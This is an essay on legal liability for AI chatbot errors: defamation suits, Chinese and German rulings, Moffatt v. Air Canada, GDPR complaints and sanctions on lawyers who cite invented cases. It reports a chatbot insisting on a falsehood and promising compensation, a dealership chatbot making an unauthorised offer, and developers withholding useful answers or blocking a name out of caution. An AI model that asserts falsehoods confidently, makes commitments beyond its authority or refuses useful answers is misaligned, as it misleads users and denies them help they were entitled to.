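Lawsuits over individual losses can't deal with errors that do a little harm to many people. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call this problem "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They argue that it gradually damages science, education and shared knowledge. A slightly wrong account of a historical event may cost no reader any money, but thousands of students may repeat it.

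Wachter and colleagues examined EU human-rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, and the rules on product and AI liability. They found only limited duties to tell the truth, mostly confined to particular sectors. They propose a new duty for providers of both general-purpose and specialised models, drawing on standards from science, education, archives and libraries.

Providers would have to reduce careless speech and align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. According to the University of Oxford, this would include disclosing their training data and models' limitations, explaining how they fine-tune the models, and adding fact-checking and confidence scores to the output.

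A duty to try to avoid errors is compatible with the view that some errors are unavoidable. If a regulator enforced it, the duty could also cover errors that no individual has a reason to sue over. But it would need a standard for deciding when a provider has done enough, and confidence scores can't reveal falsehoods that score as high as facts. Governments would also have to prevent a public process for deciding what is true from becoming a means of political control.

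### Defamation in the United States

Defamation law is a more established route for people when a chatbot invents something damaging about them. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that US developers could be liable for such statements. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, probably doesn't protect text that a company's own model writes.

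Volokh suggests that responsibility should be clearest once someone has told the company about a specific false statement. A company that then fails to take reasonable steps to block the statement can no longer argue that it didn't know. Volokh also considers claims for careless design, for example where a developer could have automatically checked whether a quotation was real.

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley also argue that AI companies should not be categorically immune, but they are more concerned with side effects. They argue that courts should consider which technical designs a ruling will encourage. For instance, a rule that protected systems for copying existing text could discourage summaries even where summaries were more useful.

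US constitutional law limits how strict defamation liability can be. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), even private plaintiffs have generally had to prove fault in cases about matters of public concern. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court applied these rules to a chatbot in what appears to have been the first case of its kind (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination*, 2025). In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of embezzling money from an advocacy organisation, but Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

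In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court dismissed Walters's claim before trial on several independent grounds:

- **Meaning.** The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). ChatGPT had warned that it could be inaccurate, and Riehl admitted that he did not believe the accusation.
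- **Fault.** Walters did not show that OpenAI had been negligent or had acted with actual malice. The court considered the steps OpenAI had taken to reduce and warn about errors.
- **Damages.** Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover money.

The ruling on fault matters most to other developers. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that the court refused to hold a developer liable for every hallucination just because its model hallucinates. The court also implied that taking steps against hallucinations rules out actual malice. Goldman warns that comparing a developer with industry standards could make later cases expensive, because the parties would have to argue about which companies belong to the industry and whether the defendant should have adopted newer methods.

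Plaintiffs in lawsuits against Google describe more direct harm, which raises questions that this case left open. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 after an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the false statement. If Wolf River can prove this, Google can't use OpenAI's defense that the only reader wasn't deceived.

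The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its models had falsely accused him of sexual crimes and cited invented sources. Google responded that hallucination is a known problem that it discloses and works to reduce. Under a fault rule, that response could help Google by showing care, but it could also hurt the company if Starbuck proves that Google knew about these particular statements and failed to act.

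### Fault and notice in China

Two Chinese cases show how a fault rule can lead to opposite results. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university didn't have. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

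Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, report the court's reasoning in detail. The promise of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make such an offer. The court also refused to apply strict product liability, for four reasons:

1. The chatbot was a service without one specific purpose or a workable quality standard.
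2. The information it produced was not usually highly dangerous.
3. The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control what it would say.
4. Strict liability could place too heavy a burden on the industry.

The court then set out what reasonable care required. A provider must strictly screen out content the law prohibits. It must prominently tell users that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings when important interests are at stake. It must also use common industry measures to improve accuracy, such as retrieval. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval, so the court found no fault. Liang also offered no evidence of having missed an application or suffered any other loss. Neither side appealed.

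Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that these duties make providers responsible for the result when it comes to prohibited content, but only for making a reasonable effort when it comes to accuracy, since current methods can't remove every hallucination.

The lawyer Li Xiaoliang fared better against the search company Baidu. In September 2024, Li found a false claim in Baidu's AI answers that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Li sent a legal letter and complained repeatedly, but the claim never disappeared completely. Baidu argued in court that hallucinations are unpredictable and that the law should treat it as a neutral provider of technology.

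The court found Baidu at fault, and an appeal court in Nanjing upheld the decision but did not impose strict liability (MLex, *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation*, 2026). Li received an apology but no money. The court took into account that the technology was at an early stage and that Baidu had taken some corrective measures.

Li's complaints help explain the different outcomes. A developer can't foresee every false statement its model might make about millions of people, but it can foresee that a reported one will recur if it isn't fixed. Li also suffered damage to his reputation, whereas Liang claimed an economic loss without proving it.

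On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued national guidance that makes fault the default basis for liability when AI causes harm, unless another law provides otherwise. Under the guidance, as Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (2026), judges should consider the system's autonomy and transparency, its risks, the precautions taken and each party's ability to foresee and control the harm. A provider that receives proper notice of content infringing someone's personality rights, such as the right to reputation, may be liable if it doesn't act promptly. The guidance creates no new law, but it carries considerable authority in Chinese courts.

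### The Munich ruling against Google

In the Munich case, when someone typed the name of an online shop run by a Munich publishing house, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices, including subscription traps. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, which didn't mention the publisher.

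The publisher and a sister company complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had still produced a similar answer.

German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes an infringement, and an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's. Search engines have usually been treated as indirect interferers, who have to act only after notice of an obvious violation. LG München I treated Google as a direct interferer because the overview used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. An order to stop such an infringement doesn't require fault.

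The court gave several reasons for not extending the search engines' privilege to AI Overviews. Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on, even without contacting their authors. People could find their way around the internet using ordinary search results, so the overviews were useful but not essential. And if Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over the invented connection, because no website had asserted it.

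The injunction covers most of the statements the publisher and its sister company complained about, and each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000. In practice, it may require less of Google than "liability without fault" suggests. The court considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide because Google had received one. German law also normally requires fault before a court awards damages for this kind of harm.

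*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) places the decision alongside rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that accepted similar responsibility under different laws. It concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". This conclusion overstates the decision's authority, because a regional court's preliminary injunction does not bind other courts (The Next Web, *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*, 2026). Google has said it will appeal (ASIS International, 2026), and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal in its own case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

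### The legal effect of disclaimers

Warning users that a chatbot can make mistakes helped the developers in the Georgia and Hangzhou cases. The Georgia court considered how the warning affected what a reasonable reader would believe, while the Hangzhou court treated it as part of the care the provider owed its users. Neither ruling means that a disclaimer is enough by itself, because Riehl, the reader in the Georgia case, also had his own reasons to disbelieve the output, and the Hangzhou provider had also taken technical measures.

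A disclaimer is a weaker defence against someone who never used the chatbot. Liang had accepted the user agreement, but a person defamed by a chatbot usually hasn't agreed to any terms. Volokh compares the disclaimer to a newspaper's labelling of a damaging accusation as a rumour, which doesn't normally protect the newspaper from liability.

Google told the Munich court that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. It compared the overviews to newspaper headlines, which can be unlawful even if the article corrects the impression. The overview in the case contained no warning that it might be unreliable, and the court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Next Web cites studies in which barely 1% of users clicked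 on a source in an AI Overview.

The court's reasoning leaves open how much a prominent warning would have helped. A specific warning, such as "I found no source connecting these companies", might do more than a general notice to change how readers understand an answer.

### Whether liability would make chatbots too cautious

Developers and some courts fear that strict liability would make chatbots less useful. In Song and Wu's article, Xiao Wan, a judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court, warns that it could have a chilling effect while the technology is still developing.

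Suppose a correct answer is worth $4 in total, of which the developer earns $1 and the user gets the rest, while a wrong answer causes $4 of harm. Answering does more good than harm on average if the probability of being right, p, is above 50%. But a developer that pays for all the harm gains from answering only if

p × $1 > (1 − p) × $4,

which requires p to be above 80%. It would therefore withhold answers that are 50% to 80% likely to be right, even though users would benefit from them on average. With no liability at all, it would gain from answering every question, including those where the answer was probably wrong.

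Liability therefore works like the penalties in benchmarks, except that the penalty depends on who benefits as well as on the harm. A fault rule can reduce the problem if courts account for the useful answers that a more cautious model would have withheld, though judges may find that hard to estimate.

Blocking a person's name is another cautious response. NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (September 2026) reported that Baidu had apologised to Li in writing and that its AI now seemed to block his name. Blocking prevents the false claim from recurring, but it may also keep potential clients from learning true things about Li, a practising lawyer.

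A related objection is that one model has many uses, so no single safety standard fits it. The same model may write a birthday poem and answer a question about chemotherapy, and its developer often doesn't know which deployers will offer it or for what purpose. This is a good argument against applying one accuracy requirement to every answer. It is weaker where the developer has built a service for a narrower task, as Google did with its search summaries.

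Speech protections may also limit liability. If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech in the United States, strict liability for false statements on public matters will be hard to reconcile with *Gertz*. Whether it counts remains unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

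The Munich court accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression but gave it little weight, because an algorithm produced the overview, which did not express anyone's conviction, and because offering it was mainly a commercial activity. ASIS International overstates the ruling when it says that AI statements have no free-speech protection. The court balanced Google's rights against the publisher's, and false factual claims counted heavily in the publisher's favour.

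### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another way to challenge false statements about people. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A regulator can act on a complaint without proof that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it.

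The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this law against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more harmful error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a disclaimer doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

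These complaints raise the question of whether the law can require developers to do something they don't know how to do. A model doesn't store a birthday in a database entry that the company could correct, though filters and retrieval can change what the chatbot says. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the companies in the Munich case could not rely on it.

### Product liability laws

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly applies strict liability to software. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software however a company supplies it, including through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely.

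The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Harm from a chatbot's error | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data not used for professional purposes | Yes |
| Purely financial loss, such as a missed refund | No |
| Damage to reputation or privacy alone | No |
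| Losses suffered by a company | No |

Neither Liang's claim nor the Munich publisher's would therefore qualify. Someone who became ill after following a wrong answer about a medicine might have a claim, but it is unsettled whether the directive covers false answers. According to its preamble, information is not a product, and a false answer is information produced by software.

In the *KRONE* case (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The paper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the newspaper's advice. An injured user could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer.

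Even if the software counts as the product, a court must still decide what safety people are entitled to expect. Warnings can affect that expectation, although a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability under the directive. In most cases, developers can avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for hallucinations, since developers have documented them for years.

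The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs most claims for lost money or reputation.

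US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. Zhao, writing after China's September 2026 guidance, notes that the United States still has no comparable nationwide standard, so courts apply state law case by case.

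The bill would also make deployers liable in some circumstances, for example if they substantially modified a system. The rulings in Georgia, Hangzhou, Nanjing and Munich give little guidance on dividing responsibility between developers and deployers, because each defendant offered its own AI system directly to the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by contrast, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what the chatbot on its website told a customer.

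## The case for holding deployers and users responsible

A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after the airline's chatbot gave a bereaved customer the wrong refund rule. Other courts have since taken a similar view of deployers, though they have decided few cases. Users have been held responsible for chatbots' errors mainly when they are professionals who pass those errors on. By 23 November 2026, a researcher had counted 2,334 court cases worldwide involving hallucinated material, and the consequences for lawyers ranged from a warning to a two-year ban.

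### What a deployer controls

A retailer that puts a support chatbot on its website decides which questions the chatbot may answer, which documents it consults, what warnings appear beside it and when it hands over to a person. The retailer also knows the right answers. The developer of the underlying model has probably never read the retailer's refund policy and won't notice when it changes.

The deployer also invites people to rely on the chatbot. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law article from Syracuse University, compares this to the rule of apparent authority. Under that rule, an agent's promise binds a company if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the agent had the authority to make it, whatever the company privately told the agent. A chatbot with the company's logo and an official customer-service role can easily give that impression.

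Even a small clinic can keep its chatbot away from questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm. The main objection to holding deployers responsible is that they can't retrain the model or predict what it will say, and a small clinic has no means of examining it, but limiting which questions the chatbot handles requires none of these abilities.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a bereavement fare, a discount for people who travel because a close relative has died. Jake Moffatt looked for flights between Vancouver and Toronto on Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it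 didn't accept applications after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. The following February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This was Rivers's interpretation, though some later accounts, such as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), present it as the airline's own statement. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission"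 and answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers found that the airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. The airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms but didn't produce them, so that defence failed too.

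Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision imply damages of C$670.88, so slips in the arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

This was formally fault-based liability, but Rivers inferred carelessness from the contradictory answers and the airline's failure to explain them, without any evidence about how it had tested the chatbot. A deployer with good records of its testing might do better. Rivers also didn't address language models in particular. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the error may not have been a hallucination.

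The Munich court later gave a similar answer when Google argued that users could check its AI Overviews themselves. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome that ruling as the kind of accountability society needs.

### Later cases against deployers

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a German cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors. Its website chatbot had described both as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title neither held. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, this claim had never appeared elsewhere on the website. The company had advertised there that other doctors it employed had specialist qualifications, so the chatbot may have attributed those qualifications to the wrong doctors.

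Aesthetify switched the chatbot off but wouldn't give a formal undertaking not to repeat the claims, and the court ordered it to stop. Eckert (2026) explains in *Liability for AI* that the court treated the chatbot as part of the company's business organisation instead of a third party. The court added that the company would be responsible even if the chatbot had been trained only on accurate data. The case is about misleading advertising, and the order, which is under appeal, didn't award anyone compensation.

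Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar result, but also describes a general Swiss standard that is less strict. Under that standard, a company must choose its AI tool carefully, organise its use properly and monitor the output. A company that did all this could still be responsible under the Hamm ruling.

In 2026, a chatbot called Quinn at the dealership BMW Toronto offered to buy an X3 from a customer named Giacomelli for enough to pay off the car loan. A sales representative then withdrew the offer and said the car was worth $20,000, more than $7,000 below the chatbot's offer. The dispute never reached a court. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* says that Canadian law supports the customer and cites Moffatt's case, but this overstates the precedent. Moffatt recovered a loss caused by relying on a careless statement, whereas a customer who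 hasn't yet acted on an offer would have to show that the offer itself was binding.

Apparent authority could support such a claim, although the Hangzhou court held that a chatbot's promise of compensation didn't bind its provider. BMW Toronto honoured its chatbot's X3 offer after press coverage and now leaves these deals to humans, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026).

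DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of 15 June. The law firm sees the Canadian and German rulings as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their websites say. In California, AB 316 already prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue comparative fault, meaning that someone else was partly to blame and should bear part of the loss.

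### Professionals who pass errors on

Moffatt was the victim of the chatbot's error. A lawyer who files a court decision invented by a chatbot passes the error on to a judge, an opponent and a client, none of whom chose to use the chatbot. The lawyer has a professional duty to check, knows how and usually has access to the source. Checking that a case exists takes a few minutes.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the source of the count of 2,334, records that the lawyers first stood by the cases and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly,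 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion.

Courts have since gone much further in some cases. The US examples below come from a review of the database by Vaquill AI, which sells legal data.

| Case | Date | Consequence for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
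| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest US sum in the database for a case involving a lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court |
| European Court of Human Rights | November 2026 | Two-year ban from representing applicants there |

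Most lawyers pay far less than the Oregon figure. In US cases where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000, including awards of legal fees. Courts often punish lawyers for how they respond to the error as well as for the error. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more open.

The European case shows why judges have little sympathy. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), the lawyer's submissions cited invented cases, made-up paragraphs from real cases, and real decisions that contradicted her argument. A quick search of the court's own case-law database would have exposed many of the mistakes. The court had to spend considerable time checking her work.

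When a lawyer relies on a chatbot's errors, the client sometimes suffers most. In New Mexico, a lawyer's appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The court fined the lawyer, but the fine doesn't improve the client's appeal.

The case against lawyers is a little weaker when they use tools sold to them for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they used retrieval. Vendors invite lawyers to rely on these tools, much as Air Canada invited reliance on its chatbot. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that even tools from trusted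 providers carry this risk. A vendor's promises could support a lawyer's claim against the vendor, but they don't remove the lawyer's duty to the court.

Some judges have extended the duty to check citations to opposing lawyers. The ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which the judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations. The judge didn't sanction that lawyer, who had cited no invented cases, but said courts shouldn't be the last line of defence.

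### Whether sanctions have reduced invented citations

Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the latest count as 2,334. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. It includes warnings, so not every case led to sanctions.

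The publicity around *Mata* didn't stop lawyers from filing invented material. Vaquill AI counted four US cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. More lawyers also used AI over this period, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were, so the share containing invented material may have risen or fallen.

The quarterly totals have begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases worldwide for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Part of this fall may come from delays in finding cases. These figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 from before 2026 if Charlotin dates cases by the court's decision. But the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, so he must have found a large share of the earlier cases after that. The totals for recent months will probably also rise as he finds more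 cases.

If the decline is real, sanctions are only one possible cause. Charlotin attributes most of it to better models and tools. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* is less confident that the models have improved, because rates of legal hallucination haven't fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. Newer models also cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

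Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* points out that without central records of sanctions, nobody can tell whether larger ones deter people. Comparing similar courts with different penalties would give better evidence than the worldwide total. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

### Users who can't check

Most of the US cases in the database, 885 of 1,492 by Vaquill AI's count, involved people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argues that it is no surprise that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools, but that it is a scandal that the tools have damaged so many of their cases (quoted in Willison, 2025).

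Courts have treated such people unevenly. In June 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees. A month earlier, an Australian court rejected an appeal that cited fictitious authorities, but imposed no penalty on the man who had prepared it himself.

A lay litigant can often find out whether a cited case exists, at least where judgments are free online, but deciding whether it supports the argument takes legal training. It therefore seems fair to require almost everyone to check that the cases they cite exist, but to require only professionals to judge what those cases mean.

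Moffatt was even less able to check the chatbot's answer, because only Air Canada could say what its policy was, and it had given two conflicting answers. The chatbot linked to the correct page, but most users don't open the sources a chatbot offers, and deployers know this or could easily measure it.

### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Few of these losses reach court, and contracts settle in advance who bears many of the others. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals, users were to evaluate the accuracy of output before using or sharing it, and not to rely on it as their only source of factual information. The terms also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and the fees the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A user of the free service who lost $500 would therefore recover at most $100, unless local consumer law overrode the limit. Many countries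 restrict such terms.

A deployer could put similar terms next to its chatbot. Moffatt's case does not settle how well they would work, because Air Canada never produced its terms. A court might ask whether the customer saw the terms, and whether it is fair to offer an answer and disclaim it at the same time.

Businesses divide liability between themselves mainly through indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues. Developers have offered these mostly for copyright claims. OpenAI's November 2023 business terms, for example, indemnified customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but required them to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built. A retailer whose support chatbot misled a shopper would have had no indemnity for the false answer, and might have had to pay OpenAI's costs if the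 shopper sued both companies. A large deployer can negotiate a better contract, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

Insurance can leave a further gap. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so even without the exclusions they wouldn't normally have paid for a misstated refund rule. Professional liability insurance might, but in 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a very broad AI exclusion for that kind of policy.

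Other insurers, at Lloyd's, began in 2025 to cover losses caused by underperforming AI tools, under a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. The policy pays if a tool does worse than when the insurer assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The deployer still bears any losses from errors within the expected 5%.

### An example for comparing the rules

To compare ways of dividing the loss, suppose a retailer's support chatbot runs on another company's model. Each year 100,000 customers ask it about refunds, and it tells 200 of them that they have 90 days to return an item when the limit is 30. Each of the 200 loses $500, for a total of $100,000. In 180 cases the model was given the correct policy and misstated it. In the other 20, the retailer had supplied an out-of-date page.

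The retailer, the developer and the customers could each do something about this. All the figures are invented.

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Keep one approved text of the rule up to date and show it word for word | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer | Train the model to follow supplied documents better | $400,000 | $45,000 at this retailer |
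| Users | All 100,000 check the refund page, at $2 of their time each | $200,000 | $80,000 |

If customers had to bear their own losses, they would have little reason to check, because a check would cost each of them $2 and save 80 cents on average. The retailer would have no legal reason to act either, so customers would lose the whole $100,000 every year.

The next table shows the yearly cost to each party under four other rules, assuming that every customer files a claim, settling claims costs nothing, and the approved text prevents nine-tenths of both kinds of error.

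| Rule | Does the deployer adopt the approved text? | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever can prevent the error most cheaply pays | Yes | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Deployer pays first, then claims from the developer | Yes | $11,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| No liability for a deployer that meets a set standard | Yes, if the standard requires it | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
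| Liability follows the type of error | No | $10,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

### Placing the loss on the cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Here that is the retailer, which spends $10,000 on the approved text and pays $10,000 to the 20 customers whom the chatbot still misleads.

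A court doesn't need exact figures to apply this rule, since it is fairly obvious that a retailer can state its own refund policy more cheaply than anyone else. But the rule can overlook a second party whose help is also worth having. The developer's training would not be worth its $400,000 cost for one retailer. If 1,000 similar retailers used the model, though, that training would prevent another $4.5 million of harm, even after all of them had adopted approved texts. The developer pays nothing under this rule, so only commercial pressure from its customers would lead it to act.

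### Making the deployer pay first

A customer misled by a shop's chatbot knows which shop it was, but may not know who built the model. A rule that makes the deployer pay first spares the customer from having to find out. EU consumer law already works this way for faulty goods. The buyer claims from the seller, who can then seek redress from whoever in the supply chain was responsible.

The figures in the table assume that a deployer can make that second claim only if it took reasonable precautions itself. If the retailer could pass on the cost of every model error regardless, it would recover $90,000 of its $100,000 bill and have no reason to spend $10,000 on the approved text. With the requirement in place, the retailer adopts the text, pays the 20 remaining customers a total of $10,000 and recovers $9,000.

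With 1,000 such retailers, the developer would face $9 million in claims a year and would gain by spending $400,000 to halve them. Of the four rules, only this one gives both companies a reason to take the precautions worth taking. But it works only if the retailer can bring the second claim. A lawsuit would cost much more than the $9,000 at stake, and a developer's standard terms may rule the claim out.

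### Protecting those who meet a standard

Companies generally prefer to know in advance what they must do. Under a safe harbour, a company that takes a set list of precautions isn't liable for the errors that remain. The RISE Act, a US bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and the professionals would keep their own duties.

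In the example, the result depends entirely on the standard. If the standard requires an approved text, the retailer complies and the 20 customers who are still misled lose $10,000 in total. If it requires only a warning that costs $1,000 and changes nobody's behaviour, the retailer will post the warning and customers will lose the full $100,000. The Hangzhou court checked for warnings and common technical measures, which shows how easily a standard can end up requiring only what the industry already does.

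Regulators could instead set a maximum error rate and leave the method to the company. That would reward results, but low rates are hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misstates the rule to no more than 0.02% of customers, the rate that the approved text achieves here, the chatbot would have to answer about 15,000 test questions without an error.

### Dividing by type of error

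It may seem fairest for each party to pay for its own mistakes. The developer would pay when the model contradicts a correct document, the deployer when the document is wrong, and users when they leave out essential information or ignore a specific warning. California has preserved comparative fault, which allows courts to divide liability in roughly this way.

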